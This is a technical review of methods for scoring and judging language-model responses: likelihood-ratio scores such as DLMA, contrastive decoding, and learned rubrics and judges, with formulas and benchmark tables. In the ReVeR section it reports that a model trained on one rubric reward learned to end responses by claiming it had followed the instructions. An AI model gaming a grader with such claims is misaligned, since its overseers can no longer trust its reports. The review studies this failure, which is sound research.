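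R is therefore excellent at detecting which instruction produced which response, but it doesn't yet measure quality. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) gives a similar Bayesian interpretation of a related signal, which compares a token's probability with and without feedback in the prompt. Each token's log-ratio measures how much evidence the token adds about the feedback, and generic tokens can receive credit along with those specific to the problem.

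To get from detection to quality, Liu and colleagues need an assumption. Their example is a user who writes "I hate my teacher" and a reply that begins "That is". The word "not" would steer the reply away from harm, so it should be more probable under the good instruction, while "good" should be more probable under the bad one. Formally, let r be the Bradley–Terry strength of a text for harmlessness, and let y_t be the token at position t. The assumption leads to

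log [p(y_t | good, q, y_<t) / p(y_t | bad, q, y_<t)] = r(y_≤t) − r(y_<t)

Each token's log-ratio equals the harmlessness the token adds. Summing over the response cancels the intermediate values and leaves the harmlessness of the whole response minus that of an empty one. The empty-response term is the same for a₁ and a₂, so it cancels when one sum is subtracted from the other, giving R = r(a₁) − r(a₂).

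The algebra is correct, but the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. An instruction can change a text in ways unrelated to harm, and the formula counts all of them. Two of the published examples, with high scores of 29.9 and 50.2, seem to show this. In both, the bad-instruction response refers to "generating content" or being "able to generate content". This wording is close to that of the bad instruction in the running example, so it probably raised the scores a good deal without making the responses more harmful. Both responses were worse than their partners (one recommends spreading rumours to break up a marriage), so R ranked each pair correctly, but its size is hard to interpret.

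### Why long responses get large scores

The score of a response is a sum over its tokens:

log [p(a | good, q) / p(a | bad, q)] = Σ log [p(y_t | good, q, y_<t) / p(y_t | bad, q, y_<t)]

The subtraction removes the penalty on long responses, but length still affects the size of the score. If the log-probability of each token is on average 0.1 higher under the good instruction, 50 tokens give a score of 5 and 200 tokens give 20. This is correct for a detector, since more text provides more evidence, but it distorts a measure of quality because a long, mildly polite answer can outscore a short, perfectly good refusal.

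Liu and colleagues clamp R, which means that any score above 40 counts as 40 and any score below −40 counts as −40. They state the limits without explaining them, but the training formula suggests a reason. DLMA builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs by making the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. If Δ is how much training has raised the log-probability of a₁, minus the same quantity for a₂, the loss for one pair is

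loss = −log σ(0.1 Δ − 0.2 R)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) and R is the clamped score. Ordinary DPO has no R term. With it, a pair scored 19 needs a Δ of 38 before the term inside σ reaches zero. Without a clamp, two long responses with a score of 200 would need a Δ of 400, and a few such pairs could pull the model very far from where it started.

The same formula shows that the good-instruction response remains the preferred one even when R is negative. R only changes the strength of the push, making it weaker for doubtful pairs. At the start of training, when Δ is zero, the push is proportional to σ(0.2 R), which is 0.98 for a score of 19, 0.5 for a score of 0 and 0.23 for a score of −6.

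### Agreement with people

The evidence for the score comes from Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which are now outdated. The table shows how often each method chose the same response as people did, using PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset about harmful and harmless replies. The first results column covers pairs of responses that the model wrote under the opposed instructions, 1,000 of which people labelled. The second covers the responses that came with the dataset. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

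| Method | Self-generated pairs (%) | Existing pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, likelihood ratio | 79.4 | 51.0 |
| Llama 2 13B, likelihood ratio | 80.4 | 53.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, asked in words | 56.8 | 52.2 |
| Llama 2 13B, asked in words | 60.6 | 53.9 |
| Llama 2 70B, asked in words | 66.2 | 62.3 |
| GPT-4, asked in words | 87.4 | 85.2 |

On self-generated pairs, the smallest model did much better with the ratio than a model ten times its size did when asked directly. The comparison is slightly unfair to the direct method, because models were asked to choose the most "helpful, honest, and harmless" response, while the human labels for these pairs and the opposed instructions concerned only harmlessness.

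The ratio was close to useless on existing pairs, probably because neither instruction had produced the text. Both instructions are then wrong, and any quirk of style that happens to fit one of them can determine the result. The pairs don't seem to have been much harder to judge, since GPT-4's agreement with people fell by only about two points. Liu and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that responses from elsewhere differ in many respects besides harmlessness, while a model's own responses are otherwise fairly alike.

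GPT-4 also preferred the good-instruction response more often when the score was high. It did so in 35 per cent of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with a score between 0 and 10, and in 80 per cent of those with a score above 30. GPT-4 could call a tie, so the 35 per cent figure doesn't mean that the good-instruction response usually lost.

### How much the score adds to the instruction

The 79.4 per cent should be compared with the result of always preferring the response that came from the good instruction, which is already known for self-generated pairs, rather than with the baseline in the table. R will usually agree with this rule because it detects the instruction so well. Under plain sampling, the chance of a score of −c or lower is at most e^−c, so at most about 1 pair in 400 should score −6 or below. Liu and colleagues confirm that most scores were positive.

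Much of the 79.4 per cent must therefore reflect how often a model writes a more harmless response under an ethical instruction than under a toxic one. The models that judged in words didn't have this advantage, because their prompt didn't show which instruction produced each response. The table of agreement rates has no row for always preferring the good-instruction response, so readers can't tell how much of the lead over written verdicts comes from the score.

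There is evidence that the score adds something beyond the simple rule. The rise from 35 to 80 per cent occurred among pairs to which the simple rule gives the same label, so R helped to identify the clear cases. A more direct test used pairs in which both responses came from the same ordinary prompt, so the score could not reflect a difference in instructions. GPT-4's preference still rose with the score. This is the best evidence that R measures harmlessness as well as origin, but it shows only a trend across bands of scores, with no agreement rate to compare with the 79.4 per cent.

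Occasionally the score also favours the better response when the bad instruction produced it. When the model was asked for the easiest way to make someone cry, its response under the good instruction was to tell them that you never loved them, and its response under the bad instruction was to cut onions. R was −6.0, which favours the response generated under the bad instruction.

The training experiments give a rough idea of how useful the score is. In the next table, GPT-4 compares responses from the DLMA-trained 7B model to those from alternatives, again on PKU-SafeRLHF.

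| DLMA compared with | Wins (%) | Losses (%) | Ties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The untrained Llama 2 7B | 55 | 8 | 37 |
| The untrained model with the good instruction in its prompt | 47 | 18 | 35 |
| DPO on human labels | 45 | 34 | 21 |
| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 40 | 38 | 22 |
| DLMA with both responses from the same prompt | 53 | 24 | 23 |
| DLMA without the score | 30 | 17 | 53 |

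Without the score, DLMA is the simple rule turned into a training method, and this version tied with the full one more than half the time. Removing the contrast when the model writes its responses hurt results more than removing the score did. The score seems to usefully refine a label that the instructions already supply.

Even so, the complete method worked well for its time, roughly matching reinforcement learning on human labels and doing somewhat better than DPO on the same labels. This doesn't show that R is a better judge than a person, because the human-labelled responses came with the dataset whereas DLMA's came from the model itself. Results were similar on Mistral 7B, which won 58 per cent of comparisons with its untrained version and lost 19 per cent, and on Falcon 7B, which won 54 per cent and lost 18 per cent. When the instructions asked for a helpful or an unhelpful response,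 the 7B Llama model won 46 per cent of comparisons with its untrained version on helpfulness and lost 15 per cent.

Repeating the process gave smaller and smaller gains. The second round beat the first by 33 per cent to 23, and the third beat the second by 21 to 18, possibly because a model trained to be harmless writes much the same thing under both instructions, so the ratio would differ little between responses.

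### Using the ratio one token at a time

The score of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the same ratio can guide a model while it writes. This is called contrastive decoding. The original version compared two models, while *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (Fu, Hou and colleagues, 2024) compared two prompts for one model. At each step, the model computes the probability of every next token under a good prompt and a bad one, and the next token is sampled in proportion to the ratio.

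The reply that begins "That is" shows a danger in this. Suppose the probabilities for three of the possible next tokens are:

| Next token | Under good prompt | Under bad prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| good | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| purple | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 100 |

"Purple" has by far the highest ratio, although it makes no sense under either prompt. Fu and colleagues therefore exclude any token whose probability under the good prompt is less than a tenth of the most probable token's. Here the cut-off is 0.05, which leaves "not" and "good", and the program picks "not" with probability 5 / 5.5, or 0.91. When there are several goals, the program uses a weighted sum of their ratios, so a user can trade helpfulness against harmlessness without retraining the model.

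On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, this raised the average helpfulness score of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, from 1.43 to 1.76, and its harmlessness score from −0.53 to −0.20 when harmlessness was the goal. Using only the good prompts gave a worse trade-off between the two qualities throughout. On another dataset, however, Llama 2 7B became no more harmless (−0.55 before, −0.56 after), and models already trained with reinforcement learning sometimes gained little. Other models helped create the prompts. A reward model picked out high- and low-scoring responses, and a separate proprietary model turned them into instructions. Reward models also produced the final scores, so some of the gain may reflect their biases.

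Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) show more clearly in *PromptCD* why subtraction can help. They asked Llama 2 for the official language of a Frenchman's country, along with a passage claiming that the official language of France is English. With a prompt to follow the passage, the raw score for "English" rose from 12.2 to 17.1, but "French" was still slightly higher at 17.6, so the model's answer did not change. Subtracting the scores under a prompt that favours the model's memory can put "English" ahead of "French".

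Their rule scores each token as log p(good) − γ log p(bad), where γ sets the strength of the contrast and γ = 0 gives ordinary prompting. The program adds each chosen token to both contexts, so both always continue the same response. A test on questions with false passages compares the rule with prompting alone. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the passage, and its middle column shows the result for the better of two prompts from earlier work.

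| Model | No special prompt | Better prompt alone | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43.4 | 74.6 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.9 | 74.4 | 72.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.2 | 73.4 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.4 | 82.6 | 90.4 |

For all four models, a good prompt alone gave more than half of the improvement, and for Llama 3 it did slightly better than contrast. Contrast did more to suppress the remembered answer, which Llama 3 gave 21.0 per cent of the time with the prompt that better suppressed it and 6.6 per cent with contrast. Bi and colleagues also report that, on a set of adversarial requests, the share of safe responses rose from 12.2 to 95.3 per cent for Llama 3 and from 17.6 to 76.0 per cent for Qwen2.5. That comparison doesn't include a safety prompt on its own, so it is unknown how much the contrast contributed. Both models also wrote less fluently by the study's measure.

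*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) shows that choosing tokens with high ratios during decoding approximately maximises the ratio of the whole response. The paper contrasts a model before and after alignment training rather than two prompts, but the sum over tokens has the same form. R is therefore a poor check on text that a model produced by contrastive decoding with the same instructions, because that text will score well whether or not it is good.

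### The ratio in newer models

Several studies from 2026 use the same ratio as a training signal for individual tokens in newer models. They measure how well the trained model performs, not how often the ratio matches human judgements, so they do not replicate the 79.4 per cent figure, which still comes from Llama 2.

*Contrastive On-Policy Distillation* (Ruan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method most similar to DLMA. One instruction asks for light reasoning and the other for heavy reasoning, and a frozen copy of the model computes the log-probability of each token in the model's responses under both. The difference between the two, limited to between −10 and 10, is the only reward. On nine benchmarks that combine images and text, the method shortened the responses of Qwen3.5-122B from an average of 3,420 tokens to 2,810, while accuracy rose from 79.2 to 80.7 per cent. Qwen3-VL-8B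 kept its accuracy of 67.3 per cent with less than half the tokens.

Contrasting the two instructions was essential. When an 8-billion-parameter model scored the responses of a 2-billion-parameter one, using only the log-probability under the light-reasoning instruction gave 53.2 per cent accuracy and slightly longer responses than before training. Using the difference between the log-probabilities under the two instructions gave 57.0 per cent accuracy and cut the length by 57 per cent. Rewording the instructions changed accuracy by less than a point. However, brevity is an easy case for this kind of score because an instruction to reason briefly names the property the researchers want, so detecting the instruction is nearly the same task as detecting the property. The two tasks match less closely for harmlessness, and less closely still for correctness, since a model can't write a correct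 proof just because the prompt asks for one.

To score correctness, Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers*, replace the two opposed instructions with a correct and an incorrect solution. Each token's reward is half the log-ratio of its probabilities in the two contexts. They trained Qwen3-4B models on maths problems and word puzzles. Pulling a model towards the correct context alone shortened its responses and left its accuracy on maths benchmarks roughly unchanged. Pushing it away from the incorrect context alone lengthened responses until they hit the length limit, and accuracy collapsed. Doing both improved accuracy and kept length under control. Seeing any worked solution seems to make a model terser and more confident, and subtracting the two log-probabilities largely removes that shared effect.

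Another experiment by Baumann and colleagues bears on DLMA's use of a total score for each response. When they gave every token the response's average score, the model did not improve in 50 training steps. When they shuffled the scores among the tokens, training accuracy was 62.2 per cent, compared with 85.5 per cent when each token kept its own score. Most of the useful information lay in which tokens scored high. This suggests that a total loses much of this information, but the experiment did not test DLMA directly, because the training used only incorrect responses and there were no correct ones for a total to distinguish them from.

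The bad side of the contrast is harder to choose than the good side. *RLCSD* (2026), which shares two authors with DLMA, contrasts correct and incorrect solutions in a similar way. Using a single incorrect solution made the signal unstable, because it often contained a different mistake from the response being scored, so *RLCSD* averages the probabilities over several incorrect solutions. A single bad instruction may have the same weakness, since a response can be harmful in ways that the word "toxic" does not cover.

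*Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (2026), from Salesforce, makes a more general objection to signals of this kind. A log-ratio measures how a model's predictions change when its context changes, but a trainer wants to know how the outcome would change if the token were different. In the paper's experiments, the 10 per cent of tokens where the model was most uncertain accounted for 57 to 71 per cent of the total size of the scores, yet their scores were the least informative about the quality of the reasoning. If R behaves the same way, a few uncertain tokens could determine the result of a comparison between two long responses.

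### What the method needs from a model

Scoring a pair takes fairly little computation, because the model only reads two finished texts under two instructions and generates nothing new. But it requires log-probabilities for existing text, which rules out chat windows and interfaces that return them only for newly generated tokens. Contrastive decoding requires more access to the model, because the program must get the probabilities of all plausible next tokens under both prompts and be able to choose among those tokens. It also roughly doubles the computation for each token.

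Having an open model score a closed model's responses seems unlikely to get around this, because Llama 2 did so badly on text from other sources. The method works best when the same model writes and scores the responses, which in practice means using a model with open weights or one's own.

Scoring is harder for models that reason before answering. The probability of the final answer under an instruction depends on all the lines of reasoning that could have led to it, and cannot be computed in a single pass. Ruan and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring the reasoning and the answer together as one text. This suits their purpose, because they are trying to shorten the reasoning. For a judgement of harmlessness, it would mix the quality of the answer with the style of the reasoning, which is often much longer than the answer.

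## Turning the difference between a good and a bad response into written criteria

A likelihood-ratio score gives no reasons, and computing it requires access to the model's probabilities. A model can also take a preferred response and a rejected one, explain in writing why the first is better, and turn that explanation into a rubric for grading other responses. Rubrics work in any chat window, and people can read them and object to them. They may improve grading, since one sentence about what matters in a category raised GPT-5.4's accuracy more than any scored example did. A rubric can also include criteria specific to a single request.

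### From two responses to a rubric

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, start from public preference pairs, so they already know which response in each pair is better. They then take four steps:

1. Describe both responses. A model picks the qualities that matter for the request, such as logical consistency or safety, and assesses each response on them. For every assessment it has to quote the relevant part of the request and of the response, which makes it harder to invent faults.
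2. Extract the differences. The two descriptions go into one prompt, labelled as preferred and rejected.
3. Generalise. A large model, Qwen3-235B, writes a short list of criteria that explains the gap.
4. Check. A model judges the same pair again using the new rubric. If it picks the wrong response, the researchers discard the rubric.

Suppose someone wants a two-sentence note telling their landlord that the kitchen tap leaks. The preferred response is "The kitchen tap has been leaking since Monday. Could you send a plumber this week?" The rejected one is "I hope you are well. There is a problem in the kitchen. It would be good to talk about it at some point." A third response, written later, is "The kitchen tap is leaking. Water is dripping into the cupboard below."

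| Preferred | Rejected | Criterion | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences | Three sentences | Has exactly two sentences | Pass |
| "tap has been leaking" | "a problem in the kitchen" | Says that the kitchen tap leaks | Pass |
| "send a plumber this week" | "talk about it at some point" | Asks for a repair | Fail |

The preferred response meets all three criteria and the rejected one meets none, so the rubric passes the check. The third response meets two, so it gets 0.67 if the grade is the share of criteria met. The criterion it fails shows what to add.

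Generalising from a pair to a criterion is easy to get wrong. "Mentions a plumber" and "names a day of the week" both fit this pair as well as "asks for a repair" does, but "mentions a plumber" would fail a note that asks the landlord to fix the tap. The check can't rule out the plumber or weekday criterion, because both reproduce the known preference.

In actual use, a judge receives pairs of responses with no label showing which one is preferred. Liu and colleagues therefore used rubrics from 3,000 pairs to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to write rubrics. This generator reads a request and two unlabelled responses and writes criteria for that pair, which a judge then uses to choose between them. A model could apply the same procedure to two of its own drafts, although a judge may still favour its own text even with a rubric.

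### How much the rubrics help

The next table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the preferred response. All three versions use Qwen3-8B. The generator in the middle row learned from rubrics that the large model wrote without first describing the responses.

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 79.7 | 74.7 | 74.9 | 76.4 |
| Rubric written in one step | 86.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 79.0 |
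| CDRRM | 90.4 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 85.8 |

The largest difference is on RM-Bench, where the errors are subtle and the responses vary in length and formatting. One-step rubrics gained almost nothing there, while CDRRM gained 11.4 points. In one published case, the request was for a function called `int_to_mini_romank`, and the rejected response left off the final "k". The judge without a rubric mistook the correct name for a typo. The one-step rubric covered lowercase numerals, syntax errors and test code, but not the name. CDRRM's first criterion was the exact name, since the missing "k" is easy to notice when the two responses are side by side.

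The generator needed little data. The average was 85.6 per cent with rubrics from 1,000 pairs and 86.0 per cent with rubrics from 12,000. Training the judge as well raised the average from 85.8 to 87.0 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the criteria.

CDRRM took its preference pairs from an earlier project, *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). *OpenRubrics* also had a model explain known preferences, but without describing each response separately. It divides criteria into *hard rules*, which the request states explicitly, and *principles*, which are broader qualities such as sound reasoning. Its rubric generator is trained on rubrics based on response pairs but reads only the request when in use, so one rubric can be used to grade any number of responses.

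The trained OpenRubrics generator and judge, each with 8 billion parameters, averaged 70.1 per cent on ten sets of pairs. The same base model averaged 57.7 per cent when it wrote and applied its own rubrics without training. Because training changed both the generator and the judge, the 12.4-point difference doesn't measure the value of the rubrics alone.

A rubric can also make a judge less accurate on some comparisons. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write rubrics for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to apply. The judge's average accuracy rose from 64.9 to 71.3 per cent, but its accuracy on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs fell from 89.6 to 79.6. A judge that works through a list may overlook something it would have noticed from a general impression.

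### Criteria that record the wrong difference

Some criteria have little effect. The CDRRM researchers found that most rubrics in existing data had at least seven criteria. When they deleted a few at random and retrained a reward model, its accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points.

Criteria that record an accidental difference do more harm, and CDRRM's examples probably include one. The prompt asked for an executive summary of a company's website, and the rejected response used headings and lists and broke off mid-sentence. The generator wrote one criterion against breaking off, which is a real fault, and another against headings and bullet points that the user had not requested. The second criterion gave the right result here, but many good executive summaries have headings.

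*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows how written criteria can rank a wrong answer above a correct one when every criterion counts equally. In the paper's example, the correct answer is Canberra. One response gives that answer but fails two criteria about style, so it scores 1/3. Another names the wrong city but meets both style criteria, so it scores 2/3.

One study used RM-Bench to test how length and formatting affect grading with rubrics. RM-Bench supplies each response in a concise version, a longer plain-text version and a longer version with Markdown headings, lists and bold type. The study always used the concise version of the preferred response and varied only the rejected one. Accuracy generally fell when the rejected response became longer or gained formatting, most sharply on chat and safety questions, although its content was still worse. The models had written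 these rubrics from the request alone, so the problem can arise without contrasting good and bad responses. Contrasting them could still make it worse if the preferred responses in the data tend to share a style.

Their remedy is to test each proposed criterion with two pairs of invented responses. In one example, the question is which number is prime, the correct option is 29, and the proposed criterion is "checks the options in at least two separate reasoning steps".

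For the first pair, a model writes an answer that meets the criterion and then edits it to break the criterion. The original factorises the other options and shows that 29 is prime. The edited version gives only the final answer, so a judge prefers the original. This makes the criterion look useful, but the judge was objecting to the lack of any justification.

For the second pair, the model first writes the best answer it can that breaks the criterion. It answers that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. It then edits this answer to use two steps, so that it meets the criterion. The judge finds the two answers equally good, so the criterion fails the test. A new criterion is added to the rubric only if, in both pairs, the judge prefers the response that meets it.

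Across nine sets of response pairs, rubrics built this way reached 79.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.1 per cent for rubrics that the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote in a single pass. Without the second pair, accuracy was 76.1 per cent. In the style test, the full method was also less sensitive to length and formatting than either alternative. But the method takes up to ten rounds of writing, editing and judging for each request, and it depends on a judge that can tell which response is better. Yang and colleagues say the judge may be unable to do this for complex code.

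The OpenRubrics generator scored only 67.0 per cent in this comparison. It beat the single-pass rubrics on RM-Bench's chat questions, 65.4 per cent to 63.0, but did much worse on the maths questions, 67.1 to 79.6. The single-pass rubrics came from a stronger model, so this is weak evidence against the use of contrast itself. It does suggest that a small generator's criteria may not transfer well to other kinds of question.

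### Near misses and the gap to human rubrics

Even capable models write poor rubrics for hard cases. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, tested this on RubricBench, which has 1,147 response pairs in which superficial features often mislead judges. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, as the judge, accuracy was 55.2 per cent without a rubric, 59.0 with rubrics it wrote itself and 83.1 with rubrics written by people. The judge could evidently apply good criteria when it had them. The newer GPT-5.4 was no better at writing rubrics, scoring 60.3 per cent with its own and 61.1 without any.

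Sun and colleagues think "What makes a good response?" is the wrong question to ask the models. A useful criterion has to distinguish between two responses, but the models list qualities such as clarity and completeness, which both responses in a close pair usually have.

Their method, SVR, asks a model what tells the preferred and rejected responses apart, and collects the answers from many pairs in a bank of about 1,000 criteria. It then learns which criteria matter for which kinds of request and how much weight each deserves. For a pair of responses a and b, the score is

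F = Σ αᵢ wᵢ zᵢ

Here αᵢ measures how relevant criterion i is to the request, wᵢ is its general importance, and zᵢ is the judge's comparison of a and b on that criterion. zᵢ increases by 1 if only a passes and decreases by 1 if only b passes. The judge's preference on the criterion then adds or subtracts 0.25. A positive total favours a.

The weights can fix the Canberra problem. Suppose the correct response wins outright on accuracy (z = 1.25) and loses outright on two style criteria (z = −1.25 each). With equal weights of 1, its total is −1.25 and the wrong response wins. Combined weights of 0.8 for accuracy and 0.1 for each style criterion raise that total to 0.75, so the correct response wins.

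After each round of learning, SVR looks for pairs of responses that it still ranks wrongly or only narrowly gets right. For each pair, a model writes a near miss, a plausible response that is worse than the preferred one in at least one substantive way. SVR then picks the rejected response, old or invented, that is hardest to tell from the preferred one using the current criteria, and the model writes new criteria to separate the two.

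In the landlord example, a near miss might be "The kitchen tap has been leaking since Monday. I thought you would want to know." It has two sentences and mentions the leak. If the rubric contained only those two criteria, the near miss would score the same as the preferred note. Comparing the two notes would reveal that the rubric also needs to require a request for a repair.

After three rounds, SVR reached 82.8 per cent on RubricBench, only 0.3 points below the score with human rubrics. It chooses six criteria from the bank after reading only the request, so nobody has to write a rubric for each question. The next table shows the results of removing parts of the method.

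| Version | Accuracy on RubricBench (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 82.8 |
| Without near misses | 79.0 |
| Without a focus on difficult pairs | 77.6 |
| Asking what makes a good response instead of what separates the two | 73.5 |
| Equal weights for the chosen criteria | 64.3 |

Near misses contribute only 3.8 points. The weights matter far more, so much of what SVR learns is how much each criterion should count, which readers can't see from the text of the criteria alone. The bank also worked with other judges. Across five models, accuracy averaged 80.6 per cent with SVR and 57.3 per cent with self-written rubrics.

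SVR and the human rubrics were similarly accurate, but they disagreed about which response was better in 26.8 per cent of pairs, and each was right in about half of those. In one case, a user wanted a self-introduction polished, and SVR ranked a tidy list of suggestions above the revised text because it had no criterion for whether the response did the task. On safety, SVR scored 83.8 per cent, compared with 92.5 for the human rubrics.

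The improvement mostly disappears on easier material. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0 per cent on three general benchmarks without a rubric, 87.2 with SVR and 78.5 with rubrics it wrote itself.

A criterion can also stop being useful as responses improve. In *SibylSense*, Xu, Potje and colleagues (2026) score each criterion by how much better an expert's reference answer does on it than a set of model answers. If the expert's answer passes and only a quarter of the model answers do, the score is 0.75. They then train a model to satisfy the current criteria, which shrinks the gap between its answers and the expert's, and use its new answers to find what the rubric still misses. The reference answer keeps the criteria tied to the task, because a criterion that the expert's answer fails gets a low score however well it separates the model answers from one another.

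### Training a judge on opposed verdicts

A judge can also learn from reasons without a rubric. In *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-7B on pairs of its own verdicts, using a method called Con-J. The model read a question and two answers, explained which answer was better and named a winner. It did this eight times, and the researchers used human labels to pair correct verdicts with incorrect ones.

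When all eight verdicts agree, there are no contrasting verdicts to pair. The researchers then tell the model that the first answer is better and ask for a verdict with reasons, and do the same for the second answer. One of these two verdicts must be wrong, so they can be paired. The researchers train the model on all the pairs with DPO, treating the correct verdict and its reasons as the preferred response.

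| Judge | Creative writing (%) | Maths (%) | Code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2-7B | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Trained only on correct verdicts | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| Con-J without hints | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Con-J | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| Reward model that outputs only a score | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |

Training on correct verdicts alone had almost no effect. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model then learns the form that verdicts have in common. For one question, the correct verdict might be "Answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better", and for another it might be the same sentence with the numbers swapped. Imitating both teaches the model little about when to write each one. Training on a right and a wrong verdict for the same question forces it to learn the difference.

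Con-J clearly outperforms an ordinary reward model trained on the same preferences in creative writing, but only slightly in maths and code. It also gives reasons that people can check. Ye and colleagues found that it absorbed fewer biases from the data, which they attribute partly to the model having to learn the reasons as well as the verdict. Their mathematical argument for this assumes that the original model is already fairly close to ideal human values, so it explains why the effect might occur but doesn't prove that it must.

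If hints reveal which answer a model has to defend, it can produce a justification that played no part in reaching the verdict. CDRRM and OpenRubrics may have the same problem, because they show the model which response people preferred before it writes the criteria.

### Writing the rubric before seeing a response

In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026), two of the OpenRubrics researchers later argued for the opposite approach, objecting that comparing responses reveals only what differs between them. For example, both landlord notes leave out the tenant's address, which matters if the landlord owns several flats, but comparing the notes would not suggest the address as a criterion. Liu and Wang also point out that a pairwise judge can't score a response on its own, which is necessary when there is only one answer to grade.

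Their system, ReVeR, reads only the request. It works out what the user wants, which requirements are explicit, what a competent reader would expect and how a response might fail. Then it writes hard rules and principles. A separate judge grades each response alone and can run short Python programs to count words or check a format. The score is

S = H + P / 101

where H is the number of hard rules that the response meets and P is its average score on the principles, from 0 to 100. Principles can never add as much as one hard rule. Treat the first two landlord criteria as hard rules and "asks for a repair" as a principle. The third note meets both rules and might get 10 on the principle, for a score of 2.10. A three-sentence note that mentions the leak and asks perfectly for a repair gets 1.99.

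Preference labels play a smaller part in ReVeR's training. A large model writes the rubric and grades both responses separately without seeing the label. Liu and Wang then keep the example only if the preferred response scored higher, which happened in 73.2 per cent of 41,388 pairs. Because the model grades without the label, the reasons in the training data show how it reached its judgement rather than justifying a known result.

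The next table compares ReVeR with two pairwise systems that learned their criteria from response pairs. Rubric-RM is the OpenRubrics system, and Rubric-ARM is a successor that uses reinforcement learning to train the generator and judge alternately. The ReVeR row shows the version whose generator was also trained with reinforcement learning.

| System | IFEval pairs (%) | RewardBench 2, instructions (%) | RewardBench, chat (%) | RM-Bench, chat (%) | Average of 11 sets (%) |
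|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM, 8B | 67.0 | 34.4 | 88.2 | 65.7 | 63.9 |
| Rubric-ARM, 8B | 70.8 | 41.9 | 89.4 | 69.2 | 66.3 |
| ReVeR, 4B | 83.3 | 55.0 | 85.4 | 65.4 | 69.1 |

ReVeR is far ahead on instructions with checkable requirements and somewhat behind on general chat. Some of its lead comes from the Python tool. One prompt required the letter "p" at least 15 times, and ReVeR and Rubric-ARM wrote the same hard rule for it. The two responses had 16 and 13. ReVeR's judge counted with a program and chose correctly in all six runs, while Rubric-ARM's judge read the text and chose wrongly every time. ReVeR also uses a newer base model, so the table can't show how much better its criteria are.

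Liu and Wang tested the criteria separately by matching them to expert rubrics from RubricBench. They used F1, which combines the share of generated criteria that match an expert's with the share of expert criteria that the generator covers. Before reinforcement learning, ReVeR scored 32.1 on chat and 46.3 on instruction following, compared with 23.6 and 34.9 for Rubric-ARM. The experts also wrote their rubrics from the request alone, which may favour ReVeR. Even so, its criteria are still far from fully matching the experts'.

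ReVeR agrees more closely with experts, but it appears to judge less accurately than SVR on RubricBench. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote and applied rubrics using ReVeR's procedure, its accuracy was 53.9 per cent on the chat questions and 66.7 per cent on instruction following. The same model reached 80.2 per cent across all of RubricBench when it judged with SVR's criteria. These results cover different mixtures of questions, but that probably doesn't explain so large a gap. Criteria learned from contrasts still seem to work better for choosing between two similar responses.

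Liu and Wang conclude that matching an expert's rubric, predicting preferences and being useful in training are distinct properties. Reinforcement learning rewarded ReVeR's rubric generator whenever its rubric led the judge to choose the preferred response. Average preference accuracy rose from 68.1 to 69.1 per cent, but the match with expert rubrics fell from 32.1 to 27.0 on chat and from 46.3 to 38.1 on instruction following. The generator got no reward when the two responses tied, so it wrote fewer hard rules and more principles, which produce finer differences in score. It dropped some explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and added generic qualities such as accuracy.

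Better preference accuracy didn't guarantee a better training signal. Rubric-ARM predicts preferences more accurately than Rubric-RM, but in one form of reinforcement learning, training with Rubric-ARM lowered a model's average score across several benchmarks from 53.9 to 51.8, while training with Rubric-RM raised it to 55.1. The model trained with Rubric-ARM also ended 56 of its 541 IFEval responses by explicitly claiming to have followed the instructions, compared with one before training.

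## How well a model's grades track the quality of its own work

Most of the judges discussed so far graded text they had not written. Self-grades need the same kind of checking, but how accurate they appear depends on what they are compared with. A model can predict fairly well the score another judge will give its answer and still be poor at picking the best of its own drafts or noticing its own factual errors.

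### Detecting a flaw and naming it

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, an early OpenAI study, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained each model on three separate tasks: summarising one aspect of a passage, judging whether a summary contained a flaw, and writing critiques of summaries. Since one model did all three, anything it could use to detect a flaw was in principle also available when it wrote the critique.

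In one example, a passage is about a king who turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft, but its summary describes a medieval kingdom. A useful critique would point out that the setting is a game. But a model could give a high probability to "yes, this summary has a flaw" and then write a critique about something trivial.

To put the abilities on one scale, Saunders and colleagues measured each by the quality of the answers it leads to:

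- Generation (G) is the average quality of a single sampled answer.
- Discrimination (D) is the average quality when the model samples two answers and keeps the one it considers less likely to be flawed.
- Critique (C) is the average quality when the model criticises both answers, a person checks how valid and severe the critiques are, and the answer with the milder problem wins.

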